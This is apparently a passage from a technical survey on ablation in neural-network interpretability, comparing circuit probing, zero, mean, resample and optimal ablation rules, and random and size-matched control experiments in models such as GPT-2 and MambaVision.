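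Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, had already used a two-sided comparison of this kind. They trained image models to pick the odd one out of four pictures, where the rule might be that one shape lies inside another and touches it. They then ablated a subnetwork for "inside" and compared accuracy on examples that depended on "inside" with accuracy on those that depended on contact. They also ran language versions of the task. Many models had partly separate subnetworks for the two judgements, but few separated them perfectly.

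### A circuit for a variable the model does not use

The third experiment tested what happens when the hypothesis is wrong. It used the a² + b model described earlier, which needs a² but not b². The model first memorised its training examples and later learned to generalise. Its test accuracy climbed quickly after about epoch 10,000 and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500. The nearest-neighbour score for a² passed 90% before epoch 10,000, so the circuit seems to have formed before the rapid rise in test accuracy. A linear probe, by contrast, decoded a² almost perfectly from early in training.

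Lepori and colleagues searched the same model for a b² circuit. According to Boundless DAS, b² never affected the answers, but ablating the circuit they found destroyed the model's performance, just as ablating the a² circuit did. In this experiment, ablation didn't distinguish a variable that the model uses from one that it doesn't.

They reply that probing had already shown the b² circuit to be false. It scored only 54.9% on the nearest-neighbour test, where they put chance at 50%, so the effect of ablating it was "hard to predict". It is reasonable to require that a circuit pass this test before anyone interprets the effect of ablating it.

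But a circuit that scores 50% still carries information. There are 57 possible values of b² modulo 113, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Each square except 0 comes from two values of b, and the classifier stores an output for only one of them. If the circuit simply represented b, the classifier would get the stored value right and the other wrong, scoring about 50%. Lepori and colleagues make this point about the first experiment, saying that 50% means the block is decoding which number it received.

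A score of 54.9% therefore suggests that the supposed b² circuit mostly carries b. The model needs b to compute a² + b, so removing it would destroy performance. This would be a clear side effect, because the ablation would have removed something the task requires without removing b² at all. The circuit could also overlap with the one for a², which would have the same result.

The nearest-neighbour test can screen out such false circuits, but a circuit can pass it while computing something besides z. Suppose a circuit's output is the vector (3z, w), with z and w each +1 or −1. Outputs with the same z are at most 2 apart, while outputs with different z are at least 6 apart, so the classifier gets z right every time, but ablating the circuit removes w as well as z. In a real example from the second experiment, the classifier decoded b and c from their circuits with high accuracy, but ablating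 parts of those circuits still did heavy damage to the wrong task.

Passing the test may not show that the intact model computes z, because deleting neurons can create a function as well as reveal one. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, trained masks on the language model BERT, together with a small classifier on top. On part-of-speech tagging, the masked model reached 93.4% accuracy. When they replaced the encoder's weights with random ones and kept the word embeddings, another mask still reached 87.5%, partly because a word's identity largely determines its part of speech. For labelled dependency parsing, which depends more on context, the score fell from 86.9 to 54.3. They concluded that masks are less prone than ordinary MLP probes to learning the task themselves, but the results with random weights show that masks can still do so.

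### Subject number in GPT-2

In the fourth experiment, Lepori and colleagues moved from arithmetic to subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and Medium. They searched every attention and MLP block for circuits that compute whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, using sentences with one distracting noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet". They counted the model as correct when it gave the verb that agreed with the subject, "is" or "are", a higher logit than the other. They ran a parallel search for reflexive pronouns, which must agree with the noun they refer to, as in "the consultants injured themselves".

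In GPT-2 Small, ablating a circuit in layer 6's attention block caused the largest drop in accuracy in both cases. Accuracy also dropped on sentences with two distracting nouns, although the search had used sentences with only one. As a control, Lepori and colleagues ablated five random subnetworks drawn from the neurons outside the circuit, each with the same number of parameters as the circuit in every weight matrix. Accuracy barely changed, so the drop was not simply due to deleting that many weights.

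The model's other predictions also suggest that the damage was fairly specific. For the prompt "The book from the executives", the 15 most likely next tokens included "was" and "is" before the ablation and "were" and "are" instead after it, while most of the other candidates were still sensible continuations. For "The surgeons behind the dancer", the ablation added "is" to the list and removed "are". In both examples the new verb forms agree with the nearer noun, so the ablated model may have used that noun's number instead. If so, the experiment shows what happens when the model loses one source of number information and uses another, rather than what happens when it has no information about number.

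Another experiment in the same work shows that random controls can rule out little. Lepori and colleagues trained a mask on the number of the *distracting* noun, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents". The effect was strongest in the first layer's MLP block in GPT-2 Small and the second layer's in GPT-2 Medium. Ablating this circuit reduced agreement with the *subject* nearly to chance, while ablating random subnetworks of the same size had little effect.

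They had predicted this because they suspected that the same neurons compute the number of every noun, and deleting weights affects every token position. Suppose a researcher had used the circuit to test whether the model uses the distracting noun when it chooses a verb. The large drop and the harmless random ablations would both have suggested that it does, but the ablation had also removed the subject's number, which could explain the drop. Ablating random subnetworks can show that a circuit matters more than other neurons without showing which of its variables matters.

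In GPT-2 Medium, the search found a circuit for reflexive pronouns in layer 7's attention block, but no circuit whose ablation did much harm to subject-verb agreement. Ablation caused only small drops in performance, at the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, and they warn that circuit probing can't show that a real-world model lacks a computation.

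### Deleting a variable and changing it

The other causal methods in these experiments gave mixed results, and Boundless DAS gave the clearest. In the a² − b² model, changing a² or −b² inside the attention block with this method produced the correct new answer 98% or 99% of the time, compared with about 1% for a + b and a − b. This is much stronger evidence about those variables than a drop in accuracy, since random damage would almost never produce the one correct answer out of 113.

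Counterfactual embeddings try to do something similar with a probe. A researcher adjusts an activation vector until the probe reads a different value from it, then puts the adjusted vector back into the model. In the first experiment, this changed the linear probes' readings every time but produced the matching change in the model's answer at most 1% of the time. In the second, it reduced accuracy to between 1.8% and 2.5%, even when the task didn't use the variable. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the vectors acted as adversarial examples, which change the probe's reading and disrupt the model's computation without changing the intended variable. As can happen with ablation, a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have taken this drop as evidence that the model used the irrelevant variable.

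They also tried erasing variables with LEACE, a method that removes whatever a linear probe could use to decode them. In the a² + b model, erasing either variable after the MLP block made little difference to accuracy at any point in training. This is weak evidence about how the model computes its answer, because in a one-layer model only the final conversion to logits comes after that block, and the model could have finished using a² by then.

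Lepori and colleagues also trained a baseline linear probe with the same clustering loss but no mask, to check whether the loss alone explained circuit probing's success. The probe generally scored poorly, and in the a² + b model it failed to separate the relevant variable from the irrelevant one.

Circuit probing has an advantage over DAS when nobody can write down a full causal model of a task, as with next-word prediction. The researcher only has to label the inputs with one variable. But Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not allow for counterfactual interventions". They don't know how the circuits in a block combine to produce its single output vector, so they can't replace the part that represents "singular" with one that represents "plural". They can only delete the circuit, which also removes anything else it computes.

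### What became of learned masks

Later researchers seem to have taken up learned masks more than circuit probing itself. *MIB* found mask optimisation to be one of the best ways to locate circuits, and *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used Cao and colleagues' method to look for subnetworks in transformers. Newer versions often put the mask on the connections between components instead of on neurons. Circuits found with better searches still need to be tested. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour.

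*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) also trained a sparse mask, in this case over directions in a model's activations. It overwrote the selected directions with values from another input instead of ablating them. The training loss is lower when the model produces the answer that a causal model predicts after the same change. The search therefore directly optimises the effect on the model's output, whereas circuit probing measures that effect only after it has chosen its neurons.

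*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that scored methods for locating variables in the same general way. Entrants had to identify features of a network's activations that carried a named variable, and the organisers tested those features with interchange interventions. A method scored well if the network's output changed as a causal model of the task predicted. Circuit probing was designed to work without such a model.

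## Choosing what to put in place of the ablated output

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no blank value that its later layers would treat as "no output". Anyone who overwrites a component's output therefore has to choose a replacement vector, and that choice can determine whether a circuit seems to work or seems useless. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists it among the choices that researchers often leave implicit, along with the metric and the reference distribution (the set of inputs from which averages and samples are taken).

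### Four replacement rules

Write $K(x)$ for the output of component K on input $x$, and $D$ for the reference distribution. Each rule runs the model on $x$ with K's output overwritten by some value $k$, which is $M_{K \leftarrow k}(x)$ in the earlier notation. The rules differ only in $k$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & k = 0\\
\text{mean:}\quad & k = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[K(X')]\\
\text{resample:}\quad & k = K(x'), \quad x' \text{ drawn from } D \text{ without regard to } x\\
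\text{optimal:}\quad & k = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_{K \leftarrow a}(X),\, M(X)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last line, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. The formulas follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which introduced the optimal rule.

The rules are easier to compare if we split K's output into two parts, $K(x) = \mu + d(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average output over $D$ and $d(x)$ is the difference between the output on $x$ and that average. Any information K's output carries about $x$ is in $d(x)$.

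| Rule | Removes | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu$ and $d(x)$ | Nothing from K | Nothing, though later layers may respond to zero as if it were a signal |
| Mean | $d(x)$ | $\mu$ | Possibly a combination that no input produces |
| Resample | $d(x)$ | $\mu$ | $d(x')$, everything K carries about another input |
| Optimal | $d(x)$ | As much of $\mu$ as helps the model | Any constant shift that helps the model |

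### The constant part

Training adjusts the later layers to a stream that always contains $\mu$. Suppose K adds 3 along some direction on every input, and a later neuron switches on when the total along that direction exceeds 2. The 3 carries no information about the input, but zeroing K can switch the neuron off on every input, much as removing the constant c did in the worked example.

We can estimate the size of this error when the replacement is close enough to the original output for the rest of the network to respond roughly linearly. If $J$ is the slope of the model's output with respect to K's output, then

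$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} \approx -J\mu - J\,d(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} \approx -J\,d(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{resample}} \approx J\,d(x') - J\,d(x).$$

The term $-J\,d(x)$ is the effect of losing K's information about $x$, and any other effect comes from the replacement. *Evidence-RL* (2026) uses a similar approximation to explain why, in a model that reads images, replacing part of a representation with an average from its surroundings causes fewer artefacts than zeroing it. This average differs slightly from the true constant part, which leaves a small error.

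Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when $\mu$ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compared how much each method reduced performance across a set of grammatical phenomena. The correlation between the reductions ranged from 0.988 to 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller. It was 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations often differed clearly from zero.

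However, the high correlations are only weak evidence about what would happen if each unit received its own average. The replacement seems to have been a single average over all units in all layers, so a unit whose value is usually 2 and one whose value is usually −2 would both have received a value near zero, which is almost the same as zeroing them.

A similar problem arises when researchers replace weights with their average. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced ablated weights in Gemma 3 1B with the average of their whole matrix and got nearly the same results as with zeros. That average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, so this check shows only that using a tiny number instead of zero makes little difference. A component's average weight also differs from its average output, $\mu$. To keep $\mu$ after deleting weights, a researcher would have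 to measure it and add it back.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed about five to ten attention heads at a time in two reasoning models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions cut the scores on four mathematics and science benchmarks to 0. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the heads found in the same way left every score within a few points of the original or raised it. The smaller model's mathematics may depend on information from its trivia heads, or its later layers may depend only on the constant part of those heads' output. Replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero would help distinguish these possibilities.

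### Averages and borrowed values

Mean ablation keeps $\mu$, but the average of many normal outputs may not be a normal output. Suppose a head copies a person's name by writing a vector in a different direction for each name. The average over a thousand prompts is a mixture of all the names, which the head never produces on any single prompt. The average is also shorter than a typical output because vectors in different directions partly cancel, so the rescaling before each block slightly enlarges everything else in the stream.

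Resampling avoids this, because $K(x')$ is a value that the model produces when it runs on $x'$. But that value carries information about $x'$. If $x'$ is a past-tense sentence about a single cabinet, the replacement may introduce singular number, past tense and information about furniture while the model is processing a present-tense sentence about several keys. The rest of the model still has information from the original sentence, so later layers may receive a combination they have never received before, even though each part of it is normal.

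Values borrowed from another prompt can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), Senthil Kumar studied counterfactual ablation, a variant of resampling in which $x'$ is chosen to have the same form as $x$ but a different correct answer. Each later component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, taken from the run on $x$ where the connection is intact and from the run on $x'$ where it is ablated. When he ablated every connection on a subject-verb agreement task, the eight models chose the right verb between 15% and 38% of the time. A model that couldn't tell whether the subject was singular or plural would be right about half the time. These models did worse because they were, in effect, answering $x'$ instead of $x$.

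A researcher who wants a typical output rather than the answer to some other prompt can draw many source inputs, run the model with K's output from each, and average the results. Mean ablation instead averages K's outputs first and then runs the model once. The two methods agree if everything after K is linear, but can disagree sharply otherwise. In the earlier example, z is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and a later component checks only whether z is positive. Mean ablation sets z to 0, which that component always treats as singular. Resampling sets z to +1 on about half the draws and −1 on the rest, so the average result falls midway between the plural and singular cases. However, about half the draws leave z at its original value, so the average effect is only half that of flipping z.

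### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on a task without component K. They argue that a replacement can hurt performance by *deletion*, when the model loses information it needed about the input $x$, or by *spoofing*, when the replacement inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the model treat $x$ as some other input, or it may contradict what the other components carry and produce internal states that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on K, so they look for the replacement that causes the least harm beyond deletion.

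Their proof that the optimal constant does this is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when K's output is always $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_{K \leftarrow a}(X),\, M(X)\big).$$

Now take any rule that picks its replacement $A$ without looking at the input. Zero and mean ablation always pick the same $A$, while resampling picks it at random. Because $A$ is independent of the input, the rule's average loss is $\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$. The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value that makes $g$ smallest, so $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$. An average of numbers can't be lower than the lowest of them, and therefore

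$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)].$$

All these rules remove all the information K carried about the input. If one rule causes more loss than the optimal constant, the excess can't come from losing information, so Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing. They acknowledge that the optimal constant may also cause some spoofing, because every available value might give the rest of the model slightly false information about the input.

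The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, in which the replacement depends on the input. It was already the usual choice for tasks with natural pairs of prompts, and Zhang and Nanda had recommended it in their 2024 study of patching methods. Li and Janson suggest that it is probably the best of the earlier measures of deletion, because a partner prompt that shares most of its words with $x$ is unlikely to confuse the model. They therefore used it as a standard for comparison. They ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in turn on the task of identifying who receives something ("Mary gave the apple to"), with partner prompts that used other names.

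| Rule | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this rule's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, about eight-ninths of the loss from zeroing came from using zero as the replacement, and about two-thirds of the loss from mean ablation came from using the mean. Resampling increased the loss more than mean ablation did, as theory would suggest. With a linear model and squared error, the loss under resampling is exactly twice the loss under mean ablation, because the resampled output varies as much as the original.

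These figures come from one task in one small model. Interpreting the correlations also requires assuming that counterfactual ablation is a good benchmark, although a partner prompt can let through information that helps with the task. Still, for the median component, the optimal constant's loss was 88.9% of counterfactual ablation's, even though the constant lets no information through. This supports the view that counterfactual replacements cause some spoofing too.

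Optimal ablation can understate K's importance, because the constant is chosen to help the model most and can improve its predictions in ways K never did. On a test set made up mostly of plural subjects, the best constant will probably favour plural verbs, which hides how much K's information about number mattered. The risk grows when researchers ablate most of a network, since they then fit thousands of constants. Li and Janson find the constants by gradient descent, starting from the mean, so researchers should fit them on one set of inputs and measure the loss on another.

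### An average over which inputs?

Three of the four rules depend on the reference distribution, so "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless that distribution is specified. An average over prompts from one task keeps what those prompts share. If every prompt calls for a person's name, the average still encodes that a name comes next, and the ablation tests only how the model selects the name. An average over ordinary web text removes much of that shared information too.

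For a question about subject number, the reference set should contain equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. An average over sentences with only plural subjects would still encode "plural", so ablating K with it would change little on plural test sentences, even if the model relied heavily on K. The set also has to be large, because an average of three or four outputs keeps much of each one and so behaves more like a resampled value than a neutral one.

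An average can carry information about the input being tested. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain. One option was to replace the signal on a connection with its average over time on the same film. That average differed between films, so it leaked information about the film being shown. In a language model, averaging a head's output over all the words of the test sentence could similarly leak whether its subject is singular or plural.

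Dhawan therefore took the average from other films, with patterns moving at 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and tested on films with patterns moving at 0 degrees. This stops the leak but may introduce a bias. If a signal varies smoothly with direction, the values for 90 and 270 degrees roughly cancel, so the average leans towards 180 degrees, the opposite of the test direction. Averaging over all four directions, using films not in the test, would have avoided this bias.

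### How much the rule changes the result

Sometimes the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the test set. Five heads are a very small part of that model, so the rest of the residual stream stayed close to normal with either replacement.

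Testing whether a circuit is sufficient disrupts the model much more than testing whether it is necessary, because it means ablating everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that measured faithfulness, or how well a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, depends heavily on the type of ablation. *Through the Looking Glass* later ran both tests on the same circuits. When only the circuit was left intact, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero ablation but in only 3% under resampling. When the circuit itself was ablated to test necessity, the results under zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling agreed to within seven percentage points.

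The higher figure for zeroing doesn't mean the circuit is better, because most of what the model writes at a given position lowers the score of the token it eventually predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these contributions, so the predicted token can score higher than in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One set of heads scored well when the others were zeroed, but zeroing that set did much less harm than zeroing the circuit did. The high score could have come from removing heads that interfered with the task. Counterfactual replacements can also inflate a circuit's score. On subject-verb agreement, Senthil Kumar's circuits were slightly more accurate than the original models (a median of 77.7% against 76.4%), which he attributes to the loss of distracting pathways.

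Senthil Kumar also tested circuits under a rule that wasn't used to find them. His method prunes connections while training a small add-on to the model, and ablated connections always carry activations from a partner prompt. On a task that involves completing the documentation of a Python function, the final circuits in three of the models scored between 97% and 100% under the partner-prompt rule. Under mean ablation, circuits for the same task scored 0.00 in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, but 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B. The two circuits that scored 0.00 kept about 1.8% and 2.5% of their models' connections, while the third kept about 5.7%. Three circuits can't establish a trend, but this fits his suggestion that the rule matters more as more of the network is ablated. The add-on doesn't fully explain the sensitivity to the rule, because similarly sparse circuits from models without it were about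 as sensitive.

Whether a small effect is detected can depend on what replaces the ablated output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched five Pythia language models for circuits that copy a word from earlier in the prompt, with separate searches for rarer and more common words. Each circuit had some connections that the others lacked. If these connections were specialised, adding them to the shared core should help most with words of the frequency for which the search had found them. Under resampling, they had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on those words, statistically significant in all five models. Under zero ablation, the advantage was at most 1.2 points and changed sign in two models. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model.

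The paper concludes that the advantage was probably a product of resampling, but its results for the larger models only weakly support this. With zero ablation, circuits in the three largest models got fewer than 1% of answers right, too few for an advantage to show. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger than under resampling, at about 5 to 7 points, but too variable to reach statistical significance. In a further analysis that included very rare words, it was positive in every repetition. The loss of significance under mean ablation therefore doesn't show that the advantage disappeared.

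On a second task, subject-verb agreement, one model had a significant advantage of 1.9 points under resampling and almost none under the other two rules. A direct comparison of the rules found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests. The paper warns that a result can be significant under one intervention and not under another without the two interventions disagreeing. Anyone who reruns an experiment with a second rule should therefore test the difference between the results, and check that the model still performs well enough for a difference to show.

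The rule also affects the tools for finding components. Dhawan used gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each of the 604 types of connection in the fly model, then measured the real effects of replacing them with held-out averages. Estimates designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measurements, compared with 0.126 for estimates designed for zeroing. The zeroing estimates were still fairly good at picking out the most important connections.

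### One correct rule, or one for each question

Li and Janson call the optimal constant the unique answer to their question. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue instead that the type of ablation helps to define the task, so nobody can identify the best circuit for a set of prompts before choosing a type of ablation. Their example uses tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run known programs. Some of the information the programs need is the same for every input. Zeroing a connection destroys that information, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy. A search using resampling therefore left out connections that were in the "correct" circuits, which had been defined by zeroing. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by resampling too, the search found them perfectly.

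These positions are more compatible than they sound. The optimal constant is unique only after you fix the task, the inputs, the measure of loss and the decision to count the *best* performance without K. For someone who wants to delete a head permanently to save computing power, zero ablation is exactly the right test, because the deleted head will contribute zero. But if the question is how much the model relies on K's information about the input, zeroing adds an error unrelated to that information, and Li and Janson's results suggest that this error can make up most of the measurement.

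In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation for their main experiments. They noted that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, and sensibly repeated the experiments, replacing outputs with their averages over altered prompts from the target task.

### Choosing for a question about z

A reasonable default for testing what the model would do without subject number is to replace K's output with its mean over a large reference set balanced for number. The mean keeps the constant part of the output and puts the number signal midway between singular and plural. If later components respond to that midpoint as if it were singular or plural, averaging the model's outputs over many resampled inputs is safer. Zeroing is a poor choice unless K's average output is close to zero, which is easy to measure.

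Optimal ablation is most useful as a check on a large effect. If performance collapses even with the best constant, a badly chosen constant can't explain the drop, and the model probably depends on information about the input that K carries. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the constant may be supplying the most common answer. To find out what the model would do if the subject were singular instead of plural, the researcher needs to replace the constant with a value from an input with a singular subject, preferably one that matches the original in all the other information K carries.

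None of the four rules can separate z from a second variable w carried in the same output, because each rule overwrites the whole of $K(x)$ and so removes w along with z. A better constant reduces the harm done by the replacement but can't restore w, because a constant has no information about the input. In the worked example, the average squared error is 21 under zero ablation, 10 under resampling and 5 under both mean and optimal ablation, whereas removing z alone would give 4. The difference between 5 and 4 comes from losing w, and it would be much larger if the model relied on w more. K could therefore appear essential under all four rules even if the model used it only for w.

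## Controls that separate the variable from general damage

Besides choosing a replacement value carefully, researchers run other ablations and test other tasks. If disabling K makes a model worse at subject-verb agreement, they check whether disabling something else does as much harm, and whether disabling K also harms tasks that don't involve subject number. Each comparison rules out a different alternative explanation. The comparisons are valid only if the researcher really disabled K, so that is the first thing to check.

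### Ablating the wrong thing

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes a mistake found in existing code for ablating attention heads. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small attention block produces 64 numbers. The block joins these into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives

$$o = W_1 h_1 + W_2 h_2 + \dots + W_{12} h_{12}$$

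where $h_j$ is the output of head $j$ and $W_j$ is the slice of the matrix that reads it. To ablate head 3, one sets $h_3$ to zero before the multiplication, which removes $W_3 h_3$. The faulty code set the third group of 64 numbers in $o$ to zero instead. By then the matrix has mixed the heads together, so this removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves most of head 3's in place.

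Huang ablated each of the model's 144 heads both ways on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again shared no heads.

Testing the ablation code reveals this error, but comparing the ablation with a control wouldn't, because the control would use the same faulty code. Huang's tests check that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's numbers, leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged, and has no effect once removed.

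### Random components

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components, as Lepori and colleagues did, to check whether the number removed explains the damage.

Li and Subramani build this control into their definition of necessity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Let $\mathrm{acc}_A(S)$ be the model's accuracy on task A after they ablate the set $S$, with $\varnothing$ for no ablation. Let $C_A$ be the circuit for task A, and $R_A$ a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of components of each type. Then

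$$\text{necessity}(A) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_A(R_A) - \mathrm{acc}_A(C_A)}{\mathrm{acc}_A(\varnothing)}.$$

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5.

The subtraction assumes that general and specific damage add up, which is hard to believe when the random ablation itself does severe damage. Li and Subramani ran into this problem in OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 components. Before ablation, two late checkpoints scored 93% to 98% on a four-option multiple-choice task about colours. Ablating a large circuit for the task cut this to between 28% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but ablating a random set of the same size also lowered it, to between 38% and 63%.

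*Prune to Probe* (2026) zeroes selected neurons to help decide when a reasoning model can stop. It discards any case in which matched random ablations change the output substantially, even if the targeted ablation changes it much more. This strict rule excludes some real effects, but it removes the need to guess how general and specific damage combine.

One random set is not enough for a comparison, because random sets can vary widely. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen region of the image and measured how much more likely the right answer became when that region held the answer than when it held a wrong option. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the 12 sets they selected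 with variants of published methods did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. Two earlier papers had each used a single random set as their baseline, which by chance could have made the chosen heads look either special or useless.

The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the chosen set, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$, so its minimum is about 0.048 with 20 sets and 0.004 with 250. Kadir and Sonntag needed the larger number because they were testing 12 sets of heads, and correcting for this multiplies the smallest p-value by 12.

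### Matching the layer and the type

Some layers are more fragile than others, so ablating components from across the whole model may be an unfair control. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 heads in a reasoning model, chosen for their sharply peaked attention. These heads were more common in late layers, so the control ablated the same number of other heads in each layer.

Huang used both kinds of control on the five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for copying. Picking the top five of 144 heads guarantees a large effect on the examples used to pick them, so Huang chose the heads on half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.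 None of the 1,000 draws of each kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

Those figures average the effects of ablating one head at a time. They show that the five heads matter more than their neighbours, but not what would happen if a researcher ablated all five together.

A matched control may not exist when the ablation is large. In some late layers, *Thought Anchors* marked more than half of the heads for ablation, so a control set of equal size has to include some of the target heads. Some of Li and Subramani's circuits have the same problem. Their addition circuit for Gemma 2 2B has about 24 components, all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. That leaves about two for a control, so the necessity score for that circuit can't come from a fully matched comparison.

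A stricter version of this control uses components that a researcher expects to do general damage. In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag stopped each set of heads from attending to the image. For two of the sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, while doing the same to 250 random sets from the same layers had almost no effect. Random heads may be harmless because most heads do little, so Kadir and Sonntag also tried whole layers, random sets of 200 or 400 heads, and heads that mainly attend to text. None of these scored above 0.025 on a scale where the chosen heads scored 0.125. These results make it much less likely that the chosen heads were merely important in general.

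### Perturbations of equal size

Ablating two sets with the same number of components can change the residual stream by very different amounts. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) controls for this when ablating features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned directions. It adds random features to a control set until ablating them removes a vector about as long as the one the target features contribute. If ablating the target features still does more harm, the amount removed can't explain the difference.

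Kousar and Zia go further in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, by perturbing the same block at the same place. In the notation of the previous section, mean ablation adds $-d(x)$ to the stream, where $d(x)$ is the difference between the block's output on $x$ and its average output. Their control adds $-\Pi d(x)$, where $\Pi$ shuffles the entries of the vector into a fixed random order. The perturbation keeps its length but loses its relation to what the block computed. They define the content effect as

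$$C = \text{accuracy after the shuffled perturbation} - \text{accuracy after the real ablation},$$

so a positive value means that losing the block's actual output did more harm than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size.

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. In the smallest model, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and shuffled perturbations lowered it by almost the same amount. The average content effect over the model's 12 blocks was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Plain ablation can be especially misleading for one attention block. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, the most of any block, so it would count as the most important in a standard analysis. However, the shuffled perturbation of that block lowered accuracy by 1.29 points.

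The same test did find content effects in DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention. In five of its 12 layers, the real ablation was significantly worse than the shuffled one, by up to 4.2 points. But ablating a layer also did about six times as much damage in DeiT-Small as in MambaVision, so the raw difference between the models is misleadingly large. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical size of the content effects by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.91 for DeiT-Small, 0.20 to 0.42 for the three MambaVision models, and 0.24 for Swin-T, another attention-only classifier. So relative to the damage, content matters much less in MambaVision than in DeiT-Small, but about as much as in Swin-T.

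A shuffled perturbation can also do too much damage. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small, which later layers may handle badly. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen entries avoids this, and it gave the same overall result in the smallest MambaVision model. A single shuffle can also give an unreliable estimate. For one block of Swin-T, the content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with the average of ten.

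A block can compute something useful even when ablating it alone shows a content effect near zero. Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention blocks of the smallest model together, which reduced performance by 20.6 points, or 7 times the sum of the single effects. Shuffled perturbations of the same blocks reduced it by 7.8 points, even when the shuffles preserved how the perturbations lined up with each other, so the blocks' content clearly matters. Across the three model sizes and both types of block, the effect of removing a whole group was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single effects, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for the shuffled groups.

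A large content effect doesn't show what the content is. Shuffling changes the direction of the perturbation, and later layers may respond more strongly to the original direction for many reasons.

### Tasks that do not need the variable

All the controls so far change what the researcher ablates. The researcher can also keep the same ablation and change the task. In the two-task circuit probing experiment, any harm to the task that didn't need the variable was a side effect of the ablation.

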